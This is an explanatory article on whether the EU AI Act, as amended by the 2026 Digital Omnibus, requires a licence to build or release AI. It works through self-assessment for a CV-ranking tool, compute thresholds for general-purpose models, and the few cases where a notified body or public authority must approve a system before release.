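# Does building AI in the EU require a government licence?

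## The claim, and how to tell a licence from other rules

Building AI in the European Union does not require a government licence, and releasing it generally does not either. Most AI systems carry no special duty before release, and most developers of systems that EU law treats as high-risk check their own work and declare the result. In a limited set of cases, an outside body must agree before release.

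The relevant law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Most are also tied to "placing on the market", which is when the provider first makes the system or model available in the EU. Giving it away also counts if the provider does so in the course of a commercial activity.

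People who believe in an EU licence for AI may mean permission to build a system, train a model, publish a model on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or sell a product. Building and training are the easy cases. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 2(8) still excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act, except for testing in real-world conditions. The developer of a very large model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, sometimes before training has finished, but does not have to wait for an answer. Publishing and selling are harder cases because both can count as placing on the market.

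### The post of May 2023

The fullest statement of the claim is a blog post on the site technomancers.ai, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023). Detlaf (2023) linked to it under the same title and named the author as Delos Prime. Readers were sharing it by 13 May 2023, two days after two European Parliament committees voted on their version of the AI Act and a few days before a US Senate hearing at which licensing for AI came up. Delos Prime wrote that companies would face fines of €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, for any model available in the EU that had not first passed "extensive, and expensive, licensing". Delos Prime added that GitHub, which hosts other people's code, would count as an importer and be liable for "unlicensed models".

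*EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* describes how the supposed licence would work. Developers would register with the government. EU states would test models against benchmarks that nobody had yet written, and a model would need a new certificate after any substantial training or if it showed unexpected abilities. Delos Prime concluded that the draft all but banned access to models through an API, an interface that lets one program use a model running on someone else's machines, because anyone who got a model to do something new would have to certify the new ability. On this reading, the draft also all but banned LoRA, an inexpensive method of adding capabilities to an existing model. Organisations using AI would go through a separate permitting review before launch. Delos Prime listed research and development as exempt, however, so even in this version the licence applied to release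 and use.

The text behind the post was real, and it was demanding. By 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees had adopted a draft negotiating position, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release summarises. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'* covers the same 144-page document that Delos Prime had complained about reading. Its main novelty was a set of duties for providers of foundation models, the draft's term for models that learn from broad data at scale and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under a new Article 28b these providers would have to:

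- assess and reduce foreseeable risks, and vet their training data;
- write technical documentation and run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

They would also have to keep certain documents for ten years, according to A&O Shearman's *European Parliament committees adopt their vision on the AI Act proposal*, and makers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The full Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. It still had to negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

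Article 28b does not provide for an official to read the file and decide whether the model may be released. Baldur Bjarnason's *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*, written while the draft was still being debated, rejected the post's main conclusions. On this reading, the draft left the existing liability rules for intermediaries unchanged, so GitHub could keep hosting model code. A provider that fine-tuned a model would have to register again only after a "substantial modification", which covered only changes the provider had not foreseen or planned in its first risk assessment. A business that built a feature on somebody else's model through an API would probably be fine if the model's provider had complied. Bjarnason acknowledged near the top of the rebuttal that developers of foundation models would have to register them, with documentation, before release.

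The text that the European Parliament adopted in June also counts against the GitHub claim. Its checks for importers and distributors concern high-risk systems. An importer had to make sure that the provider had done the right assessment and drawn up its documents. That is a real burden, but a much smaller one than being responsible for every generative model on a website.

Delos Prime did get some things right. The draft's exemption for open-source components expressly excluded foundation models, so a volunteer project releasing one would have had the same duties as a company. The duties were also heavy. The law firm Fieldfisher judged in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that models such as GPT-3 or PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the draft had been law. Bjarnason expected trouble for GPT-4 and PaLM as well, because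 their makers would not want to publish the copyright summary. In EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AI Act*, the research group, GitHub and Hugging Face asked for more proportionate rules. But Delos Prime seems to have confused such duties with a licence, when a rule can keep a product off the market without being a licence if the maker cannot or will not meet it.

The final Act kept the documentation requirement but dropped the general duty to register models. It calls them general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to give information to companies that build on the model. Providers must also have a policy for complying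 with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The article contains no registration or approval step. Open-source models are now exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they belong to the most powerful class, though Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds the Act's open-source exemptions very limited. The Act also kept the hosting rule in Article 2(5), which leaves the liability of intermediary services to the EU's Digital Services Act.

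A news search for 2024 to 2026 found no named person repeating the licence claim, though forums may well contain examples. The closest claim is in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), which warns researchers that they may be liable under the Act if they publish code or models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a paper. That is a serious worry for a university group with no legal department, but the paper describes obligations after publication and no requirement to get permission first.

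### Four questions that identify a licence

A licence here means permission that a public authority can refuse or withdraw, and without which an activity is unlawful. It does not include open-source licences, which are the terms on which a copyright holder lets others use software. Four questions help to tell whether a rule requires a licence.

1. Must the developer ask a public authority?
2. Must it ask before building, or only before release?
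3. Is the activity unlawful until the authority says yes?
4. Can the authority withdraw the permission?

The third question does the most to separate a licence from other rules. The second establishes what the licence covers, which matters because a licence to experiment would affect far more people than a licence to sell. The fourth can mislead if asked alone, because an authority may be able to stop something that began without permission. A food agency, for example, can remove a jar of baby food from the shops even though nobody licensed that jar. Similarly, under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on sale) can order a provider to correct or withdraw an AI system.

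Several other procedures involve forms, official bodies and penalties, and from a distance they look much like a licence.

| Procedure | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | An authority decides first, and the activity is unlawful without its yes | A driving licence |
| Registration | A person enters details in an official record, and nobody rules on the merits | Registering a birth |
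| Notification | A person tells an authority something and carries on | Telling the town hall about a change of address |
| Certification | An independent body, often private, tests something against set requirements and issues a certificate | A car's roadworthiness test at a private garage |
| Self-declaration | A person checks their own case, vouches for it and answers for it later | The "nothing to declare" channel at an airport |

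Any of these can be compulsory, and skipping one can lead to a fine. Certification is the most like a licence. If the law forbids selling a product without a certificate, a certifier's refusal blocks the sale just as a ministry's would, even if the certifier is a private company.

The questions give a fairly clear answer for the May 2023 draft, which would have required registration and a good deal of paperwork, but not a licence. A foundation-model provider would have had to deal only with a public database, and only before release. No authority had to give permission, so there was none to withdraw.

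### The layers of the Act

A developer's obligations under the final Act depend on the system's level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four such levels. General-purpose models have their own rules, separate from those for the systems that companies build on them. A language model becomes a system once somebody adds, for instance, a chat window.

**Prohibited practices.** The top level is a list of nine practices the EU has banned. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for facial images to build a recognition database. The Omnibus added the ninth, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts this addition as two prohibitions and dates both to 2 December 2026. A ban is stricter than a licence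 requirement because, apart from narrow exceptions for the police, no authority can give permission.

**High-risk systems.** A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or judging whether somebody should get a loan. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and this route covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, as in robot-assisted surgery. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so the same technique can be high-risk in a recruitment tool and unregulated in a music app. A system used in a sensitive area such as policing is high-risk under Annex III only if it matches one of the listed uses, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions.

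Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Most providers may do this themselves, which the Act calls internal control. Others need a notified body, an independent testing or certification organisation, often private, that a member state has designated. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with a reference in the EU's Official Journal, the system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, which makers also put on toys and phone chargers to declare that they meet EU requirements. It must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database.

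Some providers and users of AI have **transparency duties**. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. None of the transparency duties involves asking an authority for anything.

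**All other systems** can go on the EU market with no requirements under the AI Act. The European Commission estimated their share at 85% while preparing its 2021 proposal. That was before ChatGPT, and chatbots and image generators now fall under the transparency duties, so the share may well be lower today. It is also a share of systems rather than of use, and a few popular chatbots can reach more people than thousands of obscure programs. Data protection and consumer law still apply, and the Commission describes most AI systems as subject to existing legislation with no additional obligations.

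**General-purpose models.** The Commission roughly defines these as models that were trained with more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. Its provider must assess and reduce those risks, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of knowing that the model will cross it. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The decision determines which duties the provider has, but the provider does not have to wait for it before releasing the model.

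## What a developer must do before release

Suppose a software firm with 30 employees and €4 million in annual turnover wants to sell employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The European Commission uses the developer of a CV-screening tool as an example of a provider. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the firm must do most of the work that the AI Act requires before release, and it makes nearly all of the decisions itself.

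### Research and prototypes

The firm can write code, train a model and try it out on test data before the Act applies to it, even if it plans to sell the result. Recital 25, in the copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, extends the research exemption to "product-oriented" work until the product reaches the market or goes into service. Other EU law still applies, which for a CV tool mainly means data protection law, because old job applications are full of personal data.

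The exception is real-world testing, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. The boundary is unclear, since a hospital system that runs on live data without showing anyone its output might count as real-world testing, while purely technical checks might not. By the same logic, ranking archived job applications is probably still development, but ranking applicants for a current vacancy probably isn't. The firm could therefore need an authority's approval at this stage, but only if it chooses to do real-world testing.

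An employer that builds a ranking tool and uses it on its own job applicants has put the tool into service, which triggers the same duties as selling it.

### Classifying the system

The firm then has to work out whether its product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as a self-assessment by the provider, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities. A provider that is unsure can ask the authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk, but it doesn't have to. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was taking comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

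This product is fairly clearly high-risk. The European Commission's employment examples include a tool that scores candidates and shows recruiters a "top 5", which the Commission classifies as high-risk. Recruiters can override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI Agents Under EU Law* about AI agents that screen CVs and rank candidates.

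A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk because it only does one or more of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- looks for patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment;
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

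Under *Article 6*, the exception is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A ranking tool does more or less that. The European Commission would allow the exception for a tool that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database, or one that schedules interviews, but not for a background-check tool that gives applicants a risk score.

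No authority has to confirm that the exception applies. The provider must write down why it applies before release, enter the system in the EU database and hand over this assessment if a national authority requests it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, shows that the legislators shortened the database entry but kept the duty to make it. A firm selling only the searchable CV database would therefore have to write a memo and fill in a form, while the firm selling the ranking tool has much more to do.

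### The provider's own assessment

Employment is point 4 of Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8, which also include education, credit, policing and migration, and states that this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The firm may hire a consultant, but an outside certificate cannot replace its own assessment. Outside assessment applies only to some biometric systems and to regulated products.

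Annex VI, which sets out internal control, is very short. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* lists these checks, all of which the provider carries out:

1. **The quality management system.** The provider verifies that its procedures meet Article 17. They cover matters such as how the firm designs and tests its systems, how it manages data, and who in the firm is accountable.
2. **The technical documentation.** The provider examines its own file to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
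3. **Consistency.** The provider verifies that the way it actually designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after release, match the file.

The requirements are broad and hard to turn into tests. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) break them down into specific activities. An assessor would confirm, for example, that a person can take over from the system at any time, that someone monitors the incoming data for shifts, and that the system's confidence scores match its real performance. Buscemi and colleagues stress that internal control needs verifiable evidence just as an outside assessment does.

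For a CV tool, the hardest part is probably bias. The firm would want to know whether the tool ranks women or disabled applicants lower, which is the harm in the Commission's example. The firm may need sensitive data to find out. The Omnibus lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, under strict safeguards that include deleting it afterwards.

Harmonised standards should eventually make the assessment easier, but so far there is only one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies, announced a standard for quality management systems, which became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Parliament's research service reported that month that the others were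 still in development, after the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The firm can therefore get a presumption of conformity for its quality management system by following EN 18286, but must itself show that the ranking tool meets the other requirements. It does not need a notified body for this, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control whether or not the standards exist.

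The Commission must produce a simplified technical documentation form for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized companies that are not tied to larger groups may also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way.

### Declaration, marking and registration

Once the firm concludes that its tool complies, it signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The marking can go on the packaging or documents instead of the product. According to the European Commission, the firm must also give its contact details and keep its documentation for ten years.

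The firm must also register itself and the tool in the EU database before release. It supplies the information itself, and the Act does not give any official the job of approving the entry. Registration still resembles asking for permission more than the other steps do, because the Act requires it and the Commission runs the database. Its purpose is to make products visible. The Omnibus cites market surveillance and public accountability as reasons for keeping even systems that use the Article 6(3) exception in the database. An authority can learn from an entry that the product exists and whom to contact about it, but not whether it complies.

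The firm must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the firm planned them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the documentation. A firm whose ranking tool will go on learning from recruiters' choices should therefore describe the planned changes in the original documentation.

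### When the duties start

The firm does not have to do any of this yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. In the recitals, the European Parliament and the Council blame the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Guides written before the change can mislead. For example, Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* told readers to treat 2 August 2026 as the operative date until the Omnibus passed.

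A firm releasing a CV tool in early 2027 should not need a conformity assessment, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The legislators postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains the articles on conformity assessment and registration. Read alone, Article 43 on conformity assessment has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no systems to apply to until the postponed sections take effect. Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, which does not take effect until the new dates, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page notes. Section 2 contains the requirements that a provider would assess its system against, and Section 3 contains the provider's duty to make sure the assessment happens. The European Commission's draft guidelines also treat the obligations that follow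 from classification as postponed.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, one lawfully released unit is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. The exemption may be less useful to a software company that redesigns its product every year. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

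### Costs and the maximum fine

Glacis notes that breaching a provider's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The cap is the higher of the two for large companies, but Article 99(6) of the Act sets it at the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". This firm's turnover is €4 million, so the most it could be fined for such a breach is €120,000. An authority could also order the tool off the market, which might hurt the firm more.

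Estimates of the cost of complying vary widely. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission put it at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. For the CV firm, that would be at most 0.4% of a year's turnover. But the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), written for the Commission, estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which is 5% to 8% of the firm's turnover and more than its maximum fine. Both estimates predate the Act's final text and its relief for smaller firms. The firm's actual cost probably depends mostly on how much of a quality management system it already has.

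### The route for general-purpose models

A company that releases a general-purpose model does not need a conformity assessment or CE marking for the model itself. It must meet documentation and copyright duties and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative in the EU before release. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

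The open-source exemption also covers the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for it. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights does not reveal what it was trained on.

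More duties follow if the model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before a large training run begins. A common approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens:

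- with 70 billion parameters, 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold;
- with 400 billion parameters, 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

The smaller model would cross the compute threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. It could cross sooner, because the provider must also count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

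The developer of the larger model would have to notify the Commission within the two-week limit. To contest the classification, it would need evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Citing safety measures will generally not work, because they reduce the risk without changing the kind of model it is. In the meantime, the developer would have the extra duties of testing the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

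Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drew up. Its safety chapter commits signatories to writing a report on each such model's risks and the reasons for going ahead. They must give the AI Office access to the report by the time of release. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report, and the signatory can release the model without waiting for a reply. The signatory decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that has not signed must explain to the Commission why its own methods are adequate.

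A provider does not have to start the process again for later versions, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, even if it sells the versions under different names.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to misclassify a product, especially one that can do many things. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a product out of the high-risk class if its marketing or examples promote such a use. A chatbot can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. If the guidelines keep this approach, many providers of general assistants will need to tighten the wording of their terms and marketing.

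A company can also become a provider without building a system itself. It does so if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, an HR consultancy would become a provider if it set up a general chatbot to rank applicants. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A consultancy that ignores such a prohibition could have to meet all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needs to do so.

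The threshold is much higher for models. The European Commission regards a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the new version only if it changes the model significantly. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification takes a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. The fear in 2023 that every small adaptation would need new paperwork has therefore not come true.

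Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, can also cause confusion. Many companies advertise it, but as Buscemi and colleagues point out, the standard sets requirements for management processes and does not specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. A company can meet those requirements and still sell a ranking tool that discriminates. Even the EU's own standard, EN 18286, relates to only the first of the Annex VI checks.

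### Is self-assessment too weak?

In *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2025), the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung criticise the Act's reliance on technical standards and providers' own assessments. The EU borrowed this approach from product safety law, and they doubt that it can protect fundamental rights. The objection is serious for CV tools, because a rejected applicant has little chance of noticing that an algorithm was unfair. The firm that assesses the algorithm also profits from selling it, and nobody else has to see the file before release.

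The legislators limited outside assessment of high-risk AI "at least in an initial phase", for reasons given in recital 125 of the Act. They accepted that such assessment matters, but noted that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, while these systems carry different kinds of risk. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, since a body that knows how to test lifts or pressure vessels is not obviously qualified to judge whether a hiring tool is fair. It is a weaker argument for keeping the limit once competent assessors exist.

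Article 43(6) of the Act allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including recruitment. The Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The European Parliament or the Council can block the decision within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission will have little evidence of how well internal control works before 2028, because no provider has to carry out an internal-control assessment under Annex VI until December 2027.

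## When an outside body must agree, and when one can stop a release

The notified-body procedure already exists for biometrics, the first item on the Annex III list, and the Commission could extend it to recruitment. Makers of many regulated products also need an outside assessor, and a few activities need permission from a court or public authority. As with the other high-risk rules, these assessment requirements start in December 2027 for biometrics and August 2028 for products.

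### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd against a database), systems that sort people by protected characteristics such as age or sex, and emotion recognition. Face recognition that unlocks a phone is not covered, because it only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

Under Article 43(1), in the European Commission's online copy, the provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control, which the CV firm uses, and assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The notified body becomes compulsory if the standards do not exist or the provider has followed only part of them. The Commission can fill a gap with "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself, but a provider that does not apply those also needs a notified body. The reason seems to be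 that a public standard lets others check the provider's work later. Without one, the provider would both set the criteria and judge whether its system met them.

If the rules applied today, no provider would have this choice, because the standards have to cover the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. Nannini and colleagues list six other main drafts, none of which had reached public consultation in early 2026. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote. The standards will then need a reference in the Official Journal, so a company that plans to release an emotion-recognition product in December 2027 should probably budget for a notified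 body.

Under Annex VII, that body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can see the training and test data where necessary. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. It then issues a certificate or gives reasons for refusing one. If the problem lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and the body carries out audits during that time. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

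There may not yet be any outside body designated to do this work. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote after the Omnibus deal that designation under the AI Act could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. However, Team-NB knows the medical sector best and may have missed a body designated for biometrics.

The provider can normally choose any notified body, but if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This is a licence, because the provider cannot lawfully sell the system until a public authority agrees, and that authority can later withdraw the certificate. On the wording of Article 43(1), though, a provider that follows a complete set of standards could assess its own system even when its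 customer is the police.

### A self-certified emotion recogniser

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested self-assessment on this kind of system. Their test case was RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads a visitor's face and the detected emotion determines how a film proceeds. They rebuilt the original software and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They examined two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

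The rebuilt original chose the right emotion out of four (anger, fear, calm and surprise) about 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27%, compared with 25% for a blind guess. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.386. Documentation that reported only accuracy would not have shown that the model barely preferred one answer to another. A fairness check was also impossible because there was no information about the age, sex or race of the people in the training images.

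Autischer and colleagues then built a larger network, added images and demographic labels, and trained it on simulated bad lighting and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68% and confidence to 79%, and entropy fell to 0.53. They concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria on both dimensions.

The work clearly improved the system, but some of the passing marks are debatable. Confidence is now about ten points higher than accuracy. If both figures come from the same images, the model has gone from underconfident to overconfident, which is not obviously more reliable. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46%. The team did not correct this because it could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. It also accepted a gap of almost eight points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. These decisions may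 be sensible for an art installation, but the model's own builders made them, and a notified body might have decided otherwise.

The result would not satisfy the AI Act, as the paper acknowledges. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and answering its questions is not the legal conformity assessment. The provider would also need a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after release. Under Article 43(1), the provider of an emotion recogniser cannot use internal control while harmonised standards are missing, so even a flawless self-assessment would not be enough once the rules apply. In a workplace or school, the same system would be illegal unless it had a medical or safety purpose.

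### Regulated products

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already normally requires a notified body to assess software that looks for tumours in medical scans. Under the AI Act's revised Article 43(3), in the Council's copy of the Omnibus, the manufacturer follows the medical-device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. The revision also adds the AI quality management system to the assessment. A manufacturer whose device also falls under Annex III, for example because it recognises emotions, still follows only the medical-device procedure.

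In Article 43(3), the legislators made clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself require an outside assessor (a notified body), but they also included a condition that could make one necessary. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. A toy maker that has always assessed its own products could therefore need a notified body for a toy with high-risk AI, only because the AI standards are late.

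Bodies that already assess products under laws such as the Medical Device Regulation may temporarily check the AI requirements too if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus takes effect. A recital describes the temporary power itself as lasting 18 months. Read literally, this means the power would expire about six months before the product rules start, and so before anyone had to use it. Team-NB expects bottlenecks in any case, because less than two years would remain to both designate the bodies and assess the devices. It also expects late standards to make each assessment more complicated.

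The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act's conformity assessment does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. The Machinery Regulation still requires an outside check by a notified body for the products on its own list, which includes some safety components that use machine learning.

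Section B also covers cars and aircraft. A public authority must approve a car's design before sales begin, which is called type approval, and aircraft designs need a similar certificate. These are licences in the full sense, but they are older than the AI Act and also apply to vehicles without AI.

### The AI Office's check before release

The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain systems before they reach the market. This is the closest the Act comes to a central check, but it applies only if a system meets all of these conditions:

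- The AI Office supervises it. That is the case if the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath, or if the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).
- It is high-risk.
- Article 43 requires a third-party assessment of it.

The last condition excludes almost all systems, because providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. For systems built on a company's own model, Article 75(1) also excludes products covered by Annex I, which leaves only biometrics. That exclusion doesn't apply to the big platforms, so a regulated product built into one could in theory qualify, though an example is hard to think of.

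If OpenAI made an emotion-recognition tool from one of its own models, it would have to apply to the Commission. However, if it followed a complete set of harmonised standards, it could probably choose internal control and avoid the AI Office's check. A start-up that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would go to an ordinary notified body, unless the tool became part of a very large platform. An ordinary chatbot would not need either check, however powerful its model.

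The Commission must hand the testing to notified bodies, so AI Office staff would not do it themselves. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The shortage of notified bodies therefore affects this route too. The provider still applies to a public authority and cannot release the system without a positive result, so this is a licence for the few products it covers.

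### Permission to test and to use

Article 60 covers testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, such as trying the CV tool on applicants for a current vacancy. The provider must send a test plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval, which is the earliest permission in a product's life under the Act. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, and participants must normally give informed consent. The Omnibus opened this route to the products in Section A of Annex I and let member states create a similar one for those in Section B.

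Police need approval from a court or independent authority each time they use live facial recognition in public places. Article 5 bans the practice except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, the country must have a law that allows it. In an emergency, police may start before getting approval if they apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. This rule applies to the police rather than the developer, who needs a conformity assessment for the software anyway.

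The four questions give these answers:

| Case | Ask a public authority? | When? | Unlawful without a yes? | Can the permission be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system for a private customer | No, a notified body | Before release | Yes, unless the provider follows full standards | Yes |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | Yes | Before release | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |
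| Biometric system under Article 75(1e) | Yes, though a notified body does the work | Before release | Yes, probably with the same exception | Yes |
| Medical device that needs a notified body | No, a notified body | Before release | Yes | Yes |
| Car or aircraft | Yes | Before release | Yes | Yes |
| Real-world test of a high-risk system | Yes | Before the test | Yes, but silence often counts as a yes | Yes, the authority can stop the test |
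| Live facial recognition by police | Yes, or a court | Before each use | Yes, except in emergencies | Each approval covers one use |

### Powers after release

Authorities have much broader powers once a product is on sale. If a market surveillance authority has good reason to think that an AI system is dangerous, it can investigate and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It can also review a provider's written assessment that a system is not high-risk, for example when a product described as a "searchable CV database" actually ranks people.

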